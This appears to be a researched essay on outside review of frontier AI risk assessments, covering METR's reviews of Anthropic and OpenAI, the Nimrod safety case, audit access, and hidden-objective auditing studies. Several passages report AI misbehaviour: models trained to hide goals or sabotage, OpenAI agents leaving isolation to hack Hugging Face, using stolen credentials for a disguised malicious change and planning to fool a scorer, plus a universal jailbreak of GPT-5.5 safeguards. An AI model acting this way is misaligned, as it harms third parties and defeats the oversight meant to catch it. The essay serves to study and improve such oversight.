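*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a set of open-weight models, before releasing them in 2025. OpenAI retrained the models to be as capable as it could make them in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result. It did this because anyone can download and modify open-weight models, so tests of the finished models alone would not show how dangerous an attacker could make them.

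METR (2025) and other outsiders reviewed the method before OpenAI ran these tests on gpt-oss. They received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini, then met OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI asked for recommendations about its testing that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess the overall abilities of gpt-oss or give an opinion on whether OpenAI should release it.

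METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. Several were about ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert score on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA result could therefore determine whether OpenAI classed a model as highly capable in biology, which counts as a serious risk under the company's own policy.

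An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran the models on a corrected version. It also retrained gpt-oss on procedures containing deliberate mistakes, and reported how often the model had failed a task because it refused to try. METR gave its advice before the main tests, so OpenAI could change the tests themselves. Anthropic's documented changes were mostly to its text.

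OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The difference may come from METR's urgent request for clear criteria for classing a model as highly capable. OpenAI wrote in an appendix to the gpt-oss model card that it had "clarified the preparedness criteria" and listed this as done. METR called it only partially addressed, because OpenAI had still not published the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not reveal them.

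In the same appendix, OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three recommendations from outside reviewers. The first was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, but no other test covered the same material. The third was to compare the model with closed models (those that people cannot download), which OpenAI thought its past tests had already shown to be uninformative. These reasons are sensible, but by OpenAI's own count it had not adopted eight of METR's recommendations, and it published reasons for only three refusals in total, explaining the others to METR privately.

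OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and asked for one substantive deletion, a comparison of the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to the request for criteria. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Such comparisons are the best evidence of what a review changed, so outsiders know less about how METR's advice affected OpenAI than about how it affected Anthropic.

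### Chemical and biological weapons

METR, which says it lacks expertise in chemical and biological weapons, did not review the parts of Anthropic's February 2026 report that cover them. SecureBio has since piloted a review of an Anthropic chapter on these weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique that another group of outsiders published in September 2026, cites SecureBio's work as a model for future releases. In that model, the developer gives an assessor all the private data behind its decision and answers follow-up questions, and the assessor publishes its own conclusions about the risk. Under its published principles, SecureBio also keeps control of the analysis and writing in its public reports.

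The critique drew only on public information. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon, and the critique accepts that this is probably right. But it objects that Anthropic relied on the judgement of very few experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons. It also questions a test in which people and the model designed RNA sequences. The people had up to three hours, and a researcher's time costs about $150 to $250 an hour, while the model was limited to about $50 worth of text. The model might have done better with a higher limit.

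A reviewer can agree that a model is below a danger threshold without agreeing that the threshold is in the right place. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. By August 2026 it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have met the old threshold.

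The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August report when thezvi (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, which recommends that it do so next time.

### How much changed?

The table separates corrections of fact from additions to the evidence or argument, and both of these from changes to the conclusion.

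| What METR reviewed | Facts corrected | Evidence, tests or explanations added | Conclusions changed | Did METR agree with the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | 1 | At least 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 0 | 9 | 0 | Yes, partly because weeks of public use had gone well |
| Automated research section, February 2026 | 1 (expected) | 1 (expected) | 0 | Yes, but because of other evidence |
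| OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss | 1 | 7 | None existed yet | METR gave no opinion |

By a rough count, that makes three corrections and at least 18 additions. METR was still waiting for one of the corrections when it published. The nine additions to the Opus 4.6 report are the entries that METR deleted from its list after the revision, which range from a gap in a central argument to a single unexplained sentence. The seven additions for gpt-oss are the recommendations that METR considered implemented, excluding the correction to ProtocolQA.

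The count also includes every addition as an improvement, but a caveat does little good if the developer ignores it when drawing conclusions. thezvi made this complaint about the August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic conceded versions of several objections but did not change its conclusions.

Two of the few corrections concerned important evidence. If Anthropic had trained Opus 4 to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, reading that reasoning would be a much weaker check. ProtocolQA results could determine how OpenAI classed a model. The missing survey answer was less important in itself, since 15 answers of "below 50%" are about as good evidence as 16. It mattered more as a sign of how carefully Anthropic had reported its main evidence.

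### Right conclusions and adequate support

METR found that Opus 4.6 probably could not automate research in any dangerous field, but that Anthropic's survey could not have established this. Relying on such evidence could eventually lead a company to clear a dangerous model.

Some of the evidence that reassured METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. In May, it relied partly on months of such use. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer can get it only by releasing the model. If a model could cause a catastrophe, its developer would need to find that out before release.

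METR's rating scale can hide this problem. An argument can be very weak without receiving a "critical" rating, as long as METR believes the conclusion for other reasons. METR acknowledged that it would have called some of the issues with the automated research section critical if it had lacked both outside evidence and the additional evidence Anthropic supplied. A reader who looked only at the ratings would see several "significant" issues and the word "Agree". It is much clearer to give separate verdicts on whether the developer's evidence supports the conclusion and whether the reviewer believes it, as METR did in its summary.

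The evidence for Anthropic's conclusions appears to have weakened over these seven months. METR thought it was good enough in 2025 but not by May 2026, although METR may also have become stricter. One reason the evidence weakened is that the models had improved. In 2025 Anthropic could point to long tasks that Opus 4 often failed. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the results no longer helped to rule anything out, and Anthropic turned to asking its staff.

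### What the record can prove

These cases show that outsiders with access to private material can find errors that a developer has missed, and that METR will publish an unflattering verdict on a company that gives it access. The second point has some value because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews but did not.

These reviews do not show that reviewed documents are better than unreviewed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered for review, and companies that volunteer may be more careful than those that do not. Anthropic's own staff also reviewed these reports and might have caught some of the same mistakes later. Nobody has a comparable list of errors for a similar document that no outsider examined, because making such a list would require reviewing the document.

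The count could also understate what reviewers achieve. Staff who know that METR will read a draft may write it more carefully, and the count doesn't include the mistakes they avoid. A few METR employees also commented informally on early drafts of the 2025 report before the official review began, and any improvements they prompted are missing from the table.

METR's agreement in these three cases is weak evidence about whether it would recognise a dangerous model. As far as anyone knows, Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 did pose little risk of catastrophe, so a careless reviewer would have reached the same conclusion. METR's detailed objections are better evidence that it was careful.

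All three reviews also came out after Anthropic had released the models. None of the launches required METR's approval, and Anthropic never had to decide whether to delay a release because of an unfavorable review.

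## Does it matter whether the company or an outsider writes the document?

METR could ask for changes when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, but Anthropic wrote the text and decided which risks to discuss, which evidence to include and what to conclude. An outsider who writes the document takes over some of those decisions. But the developer still holds most of the facts, and the outsider may understand the system less well than the people who built it.

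### Three ways to divide the work

An outsider can review the developer's document, write a passage for the developer's system card, or write a whole assessment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the topics? | Who holds the facts? | Who answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer writes and an outsider reviews | The developer, though the reviewer can complain about gaps | The developer, which shows the reviewer some of them | The developer for the document, the reviewer for its opinion of it |
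| An outsider writes a passage in the system card | Both for the passage, the developer for the rest of the card | The outsider for its own tests, the developer for everything else | The outsider for the passage, the developer for the card |
| An outsider writes the whole assessment | The outsider, as far as the developer will cooperate | The developer, apart from the outsider's own tests | The outsider for the conclusion, the developer for the truth of what it supplied |

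Responsibility is clearest when the developer writes everything. If Anthropic misreports a survey in its own risk report, Anthropic has to correct it, even if METR read the draft.

Responsibility for a document is least clear when an outsider contributes only a passage. Suppose an evaluator writes two careful paragraphs about its biology tests, and the developer prints them in a chapter that concludes the model is safe to release. The evaluator is responsible only for those two paragraphs, but many readers will assume that it endorsed the whole chapter.

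An outsider who writes the whole assessment can also choose its timing. A system card may come out too late if the danger comes from the company's own use of a model before release. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report around companies instead of models so it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a launch.

### Outside advice in a developer's document

A developer's account of outside advice can differ from the outsider's own. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI marked METR's request for clear criteria as done, but METR called it only partly done. Someone who read only the model card would think OpenAI had met the request.

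METR's version needed OpenAI's approval, however, and a separate publication helps readers most when the developer cannot edit it.

Readers of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise needed METR's review to learn that Anthropic had doubts about one of its own experiments.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own documents in these two cases, so neither case shows what happens to a passage that an evaluator writes for a system card. The evaluator could at least choose "partly done" over "done". The developer would still control how much space the passage got and what appeared next to it, and could cut parts of it without rewording the rest. To see what the developer cut, a reader would need both the text the evaluator submitted and the printed version. OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential, which makes this comparison difficult. The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to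 publish its full text on the same day as the system card, and for the card to state who wrote the passage and whether anyone cut it.

### How METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, went much further towards outside authorship. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That is METR's opinion of its own work, but the process was unusual, and METR explained its weaknesses in some detail.

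METR first negotiated terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on the agreements. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR could read the unedited written reasoning of each company's most capable internal models. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast each company's AI was improving.

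METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company reviewed the non-public information and decided what METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report using the information cleared for disclosure, public sources and its own tests, and published it about nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

METR needed the companies' approval to publish facts they had given it, but not to publish the report itself. For example, if a company had told METR that it monitored 60% of its AI agents' activity and then refused to let METR print the number, METR would have had to remove the number or disguise which company it came from. The company could not have vetoed a conclusion that monitoring was too weak. Under some earlier arrangements, including the one for gpt-oss, METR had needed a company's approval for the evaluation report itself.

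A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for their approval. It made small corrections in response to their comments and added some information. This is a reasonable way to use the companies' knowledge, because a company can point out that METR has misunderstood its monitoring system but cannot rewrite METR's verdict on it.

The companies kept two important powers. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. This "silent exit" limits what readers can infer from the list of participants. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admitted that this judgement was subjective and that companies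 had redacted some interesting details supporting its main claims without the report marking the gaps. It said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything else important to its conclusions.

METR also wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies and that this had affected its choices. This dependence was one reason METR offered the silent exit. It also led METR to set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, and METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The report is therefore little help in identifying the most careless company, although METR did not set out to do that.

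In the same paragraph, METR said it had sometimes dropped a criticism of a company that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It did not say it was trying to keep the companies friendly. Most careful writers cut claims that fail on both counts. Under METR's standard, it would have printed an unflattering claim that it could defend well, or a shakier one that mattered a great deal to the assessment.

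Still, METR was judging what it could defend at a time when it wanted the companies to work with it again. A cautious author might unknowingly scrutinize unflattering claims more than flattering ones. The standard is fair only if METR dropped poorly supported praise as readily as poorly supported criticism, and readers can't check that from the finished text.

METR's duty of confidentiality makes its authors harder to check from inside METR too. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Colleagues who know a lot about AI risk but are not on the project cannot compare the public text with the confidential evidence.

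METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer rules about what companies must disclose. Although METR wrote the whole document and charged nothing, it made concessions to the companies because it could not have written the document without them.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented example of outsourced drafting that went badly wrong is the safety case for the Nimrod, the British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the loss for two years at the defence secretary's request and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

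The Ministry of Defence wanted a safety case that would identify, assess, and reduce the hazards that could destroy a Nimrod. New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The ministry hired BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, for the first two of three phases. The ministry's own Nimrod team did the third and had to deal with the risks BAE had left unresolved. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. In a 2017 speech Haddon-Cave called the safety case "entirely outsourced", but the review is more precise, and the difference matters because the ministry's team made one of the worst decisions.

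Haddon-Cave recounts in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Both groups included H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air close to places where fuel could collect. For many of the open hazards, BAE had offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

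Some of what BAE wrote about this part of the aircraft was false. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator that the ministry set up after the review, lists the errors in its manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*. BAE claimed that the area had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. BAE also said that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft were having about one a fortnight.

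Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected the statement about the duct, and the maintenance records contradicted the stated leak rate. BAE also got a basic fact about the fire system wrong, which is harder to explain by a lack of access, since its predecessors had designed and modified the aircraft and it had most of the relevant knowledge about the design.

### How the adviser came to endorse it

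At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting who had not been properly briefed, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ later signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

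QinetiQ had never clarified what its role as independent adviser involved. It had not opened the reports, so it had little chance of finding errors in the analysis of H73. But it could easily have discovered that the analysis was unfinished by counting the list entries still marked "Open", which requires no special expertise.

The ministry's team did no better. Haddon-Cave wrote that it had "outsourced its thinking". It put a fairly junior person in charge of the project, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. It classed H73, one of the remaining risks, as "Tolerable".

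All three organisations also assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, so the safety case looked like paperwork about something they thought they already knew. A second organisation is a useful check only if its staff are willing to doubt what the first takes for granted. QinetiQ was formally separate from BAE but was not sceptical of it.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that BAE responded to the review by saying the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the findings. BAE has a point about the physical cause, since most of the wreckage disappeared and investigators had to infer what happened, but its statement does not explain the open hazards.

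### How the ministry lost track of its own risks

The people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. So the crews could not correct the document or use it to learn which dangers to watch for.

The ministry's engineers knew about the leaks, and its crews knew when the duct was hot. But nobody whose job was to judge the risk to the aircraft had put these facts together, even though the ministry had paid for a document that appeared to show somebody had.

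Outsourcing was not the only cause. The ministry was also reorganising its support for aircraft and trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the review, says safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda". The ministry might therefore have produced a poor safety case even if it had written the document itself.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended that the armed services and their regulator write these documents in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would start from the dangers instead of assuming that the aircraft was safe. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement on the government's response, reported that the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

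At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry into the safety of British railways, an assistant chief inspector called the use of consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". A report commissioned for that inquiry argued that employees who help to write a safety case feel they own it and are more committed to its contents. These are the opinions of experienced people, in the inspector's case based on personal experience, but neither source compared safety cases written by insiders with those written by outsiders.

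### What Nimrod can teach AI companies

BAE was outside the ministry but hardly disinterested, because its predecessors had built the aircraft it was assessing. In AI terms, it was more like a developer writing a safety case for a customer than like METR writing about Anthropic. The Nimrod example therefore provides little evidence about whether an author with less stake in the conclusion would be more candid. It is much better evidence about what happens when the author does not talk to the people who run the system, and when the client stops reading.

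An outside drafter at an AI company could easily make BAE's mistake about the duct. The company's documents might state that engineers use a monitoring tool on every long task, while the engineers switch it off when it slows them down. A drafter who worked only from the documents would wrongly report that every long task was monitored. To avoid this, the drafter would have to interview the engineers or watch them work.

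A developer's own employees could also get facts about its systems wrong. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer about Opus 4's training. The company had the evidence, but whoever replied evidently did not know what it showed. A company as a whole knows its systems better than outsiders do, but this is less reliably true of the few employees who write the report.

### Stake, knowledge and responsibility

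The main argument for outside drafting is that an outsider gains less from a reassuring answer. An employee who writes that a model is too dangerous to release may delay colleagues' work and reduce the value of their own shares. An outsider has neither problem, as long as the developer does not control the outsider's pay or appointment. Outside authors can also pick questions that no company would choose for itself.

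The strongest argument for developers drafting their own documents is that they still need the expertise after the document is finished. In his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned that outsourcing can erode an organisation's skills and memory. He said that an organisation that has to outsource should remain an "intelligent customer", meaning one that understands the work well enough to judge its quality. An AI company that left its risk assessments to METR would still have to decide every day how closely to monitor its models, but its staff would have had less practice in thinking about what could go wrong.

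Blame is also harder to shift when the developer writes the document. In the Nimrod case, BAE could say the ministry had accepted its work, the ministry could point to QinetiQ's approval, and QinetiQ could say BAE had misled it. British military aviation now assigns each safety case to a named person who is responsible for the risk to life. The regulator is a separate part of the ministry, so that nobody both prepares a safety argument and approves it.

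An AI company could do the same and still follow Barrett and colleagues' advice not to name individual employees as authors. It could leave the drafters anonymous and name the executive who accepts the risk.

These arguments support splitting the document. The developer would write the factual account of how it trained, tested and monitored the model. The relevant engineers would confirm their own parts, and an executive would sign the account. An outsider would write an assessment of what those facts imply. METR's pilot came fairly close to this, since the companies supplied the information, METR drew the conclusions, and the companies could correct mistakes in the final week. But it lacked a public record of what each company had vouched for, so if a company had misinformed METR, readers might have blamed METR for the error.

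Under this split, a developer that writes only the facts could still leave out inconvenient ones, and an outsider who receives a well-organised account may be less likely to look for what is missing. The outsider would need the right to ask for more information and to tell readers when the developer refused.

None of these cases directly tests whether outsiders write more complete or more candid documents about AI. Such a test would give the developer's staff and an outside team the same internal evidence and have each assess the same risk without seeing the other's draft. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, the month METR began its pilot, but the two documents do not provide this test. Anthropic wrote about its own models and covered subjects such as weapons and automated research, whereas METR wrote about AI agents escaping control at four companies.

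METR said in May that it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It could ask each company to write its own answers to METR's questions before seeing METR's private report. Comparing the two sets of answers would show which facts METR and the company had each left out, and whether the omissions favoured the company.

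## What can an outside reviewer not see?

A developer may withhold some facts from an outsider, the outsider may run out of time to look at others, and some facts nobody has. Suppose a reviewer tests a new model for a week and truthfully reports, "We found no sign that this model can carry out a cyberattack." Any of the following could still be true:

| What the reviewer lacked | What the reader does not learn |
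|---|---|
| Access to the model's internals or training history | The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, and a little retraining would bring the ability back |
| Time | The model succeeds with better prompts, which the reviewer would have written in the third week |
| The released version | The developer kept training the model after the test, or released it with extra tools |
| Facts that only employees know | An engineer watched the model break into a server last month and never wrote it down |
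| A measurement that anybody has made | Nobody has run the model on as large a budget as a criminal group would spend |

The reviewer has not lied in any of these cases, but readers mistakenly take "we found no sign" to mean that the reviewer looked everywhere a sign might be.

### Questions and answers only

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models could usually do little more than send a model questions and read its answers, which is called black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that rigorous audits also need white-box access, which lets an auditor examine and change the numbers inside the model, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, the source code and the developer's own test results.

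Auditors who test a model by asking it questions cannot ask every possible one. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a certain phrase will pass every test that leaves the phrase out. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box auditors also cannot study a model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if somebody steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filters.

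Companies had reasons to prefer black-box tests. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying over the European Union's AI law in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box tests. It argues that they show how the actual system behaves, are easy for auditors to repeat, and work whatever the model's design. But it defends them only as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

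Access has improved unevenly since then. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, reports that some evaluators can now read a model's written reasoning and have more time to work. Others still get only days, and information they often can't verify. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access still depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. Four months after these two papers, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, for which it had read internal models' unedited reasoning.

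Developers take a risk when they give outside evaluators deeper access to a model. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and logs of what each evaluator did.

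### The search for a hidden objective

Experiments have given mixed results on whether deeper access helps auditors. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a goal and keep it secret, and four research teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded by interpreting the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it works), manipulating its prompts and analysing its training data, according to Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment*.

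Manipulating prompts requires only black-box access, while the other two methods require more. The experiment therefore shows that skilled people can make good use of a model's internals and training data, but not that they need them. Techzine does not report what access each team had, and a contest between four teams would reveal little about the effect of access anyway. If one team had less access than the others, it would have a one in four chance of being the one that failed even if access made no difference and all four teams were equally good.

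Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in a July 2025 follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game many times. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to winning. In one run, an agent examined the model's internals, theorized that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing it.

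In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test and got a less favourable result for internal access. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained each model not to admit its habit. An AI auditor investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the habit was right.

With an ordinary chat window, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. For this tool, a second AI wrote many different pieces of text, and the model under investigation continued each one as plain text instead of as a conversation. Tools that read or altered the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their habit from written descriptions of it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training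 against confessing. They made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from example conversations. One internal tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the auditor. They found that a tool could produce a useful clue without helping the auditor, which might barely use the tool, fail to tell the clue from noise, or fail to work out what it meant. Human experts might do better than a model of this size.

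Differences in how the models were trained may help explain why the two experiments got different results. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed the method of training a model on written descriptions from Anthropic's original hidden-goal study, and models trained this way were the ones on which internal tools helped. These tools may therefore have looked more useful in Anthropic's game than they would be on a model that acquired a bad habit in some other way. In later work published by Anthropic, AI agents with tools that read activations also predicted how a model would respond to altered prompts no better than agents that just read the transcript.

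Auditors have had more success with models that do not hide their behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI auditor correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of how well auditors would catch a model that tries to deceive them.

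Deeper access can still help. An auditor who has it can also ask questions, and even the best black-box tool in AuditBench required more control over the model's input than a chat window gives. But a reader who sees "full access" in a review should ask how the reviewer used it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were meant to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from each other. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI and described their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

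OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For that visit and a second one in early August, it supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and thought. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to what the other agents had been doing. The investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Allowing for overlap, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts in all.

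Before the extra visits, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept coming up in the agents' messages, was a stage of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually meant an agent that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had kept to its original two days, the investigators would have had to publish without knowing this, even though they were honest.

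They also had far too much to read. The main message board contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one and more than 30 working years for all of them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but admitted that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents.

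They had good reasons to be uneasy about this. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a label that made it look harmless. The agent analysing this did not clearly say it was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent check, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it.

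Worse, GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators never caught it lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote after the report came out that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but no group of humans could have covered the material in six days. They had the most doubt about the anecdotes describing what individual agents were thinking, because they could not always read far enough into a transcript to check them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of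 such an incident could take weeks or months, but argued that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner.

The investigation's scope left gaps that more days would not have filled. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI had set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators examined neither. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Someone who read only their report could understand one week in July well without knowing whether it was typical.

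### Safeguards that changed after the test

A reviewer with enough access and time can still end up testing a different version from the one the company releases. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using it for cybercrime. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

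This account comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and the institute's own account agrees with it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI relied on other outside testers for evidence about the final safeguards, and reported that the launch configuration blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks they had found.

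That is useful evidence, but it does not replace the missing test. It shows that certain known attacks had stopped working, while the test would have let the institute look for new ones. OpenAI's statement also covers only the jailbreaks from the other testers' campaigns, not the institute's.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It concedes that the new safeguards might be strong and OpenAI had other defences, such as banning suspicious accounts. OpenAI was candid about the failed check. If it had written only that the institute tested the safeguards and OpenAI then improved them, most readers would have assumed that the institute had approved the result.

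Smaller differences between versions are routine. OpenAI gave the institute, its American counterpart and Apollo Research what it called "representative" checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. OpenAI decided what counted as representative. It also sold GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model with more computing power. It generally treated the results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about Pro, and tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference could matter to the risks or safeguards. This avoids a lot of duplicate testing, but if OpenAI misjudged where the difference mattered, a risk would go untested.

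Even when the tested and released versions are identical, models may behave differently when they detect a test.

### What only employees know, and what nobody knows

During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents wrote at length about how to fool an automated scorer. They believed it would read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated. METR understood that OpenAI had never included such a check in its version of the test, but a reviewer who had only the transcripts might have reported that the agents were trying to get past a real safeguard.

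The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. One mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments from each other. This makes the behaviour look more like a misapplied trained habit than a spontaneous conspiracy, but the investigators did not have the scope to check.

A reviewer can learn some things only by talking to the right person, and the developer may control whom the reviewer can talk to. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo Research may interview in an assessment that OpenAI announced in November 2026.

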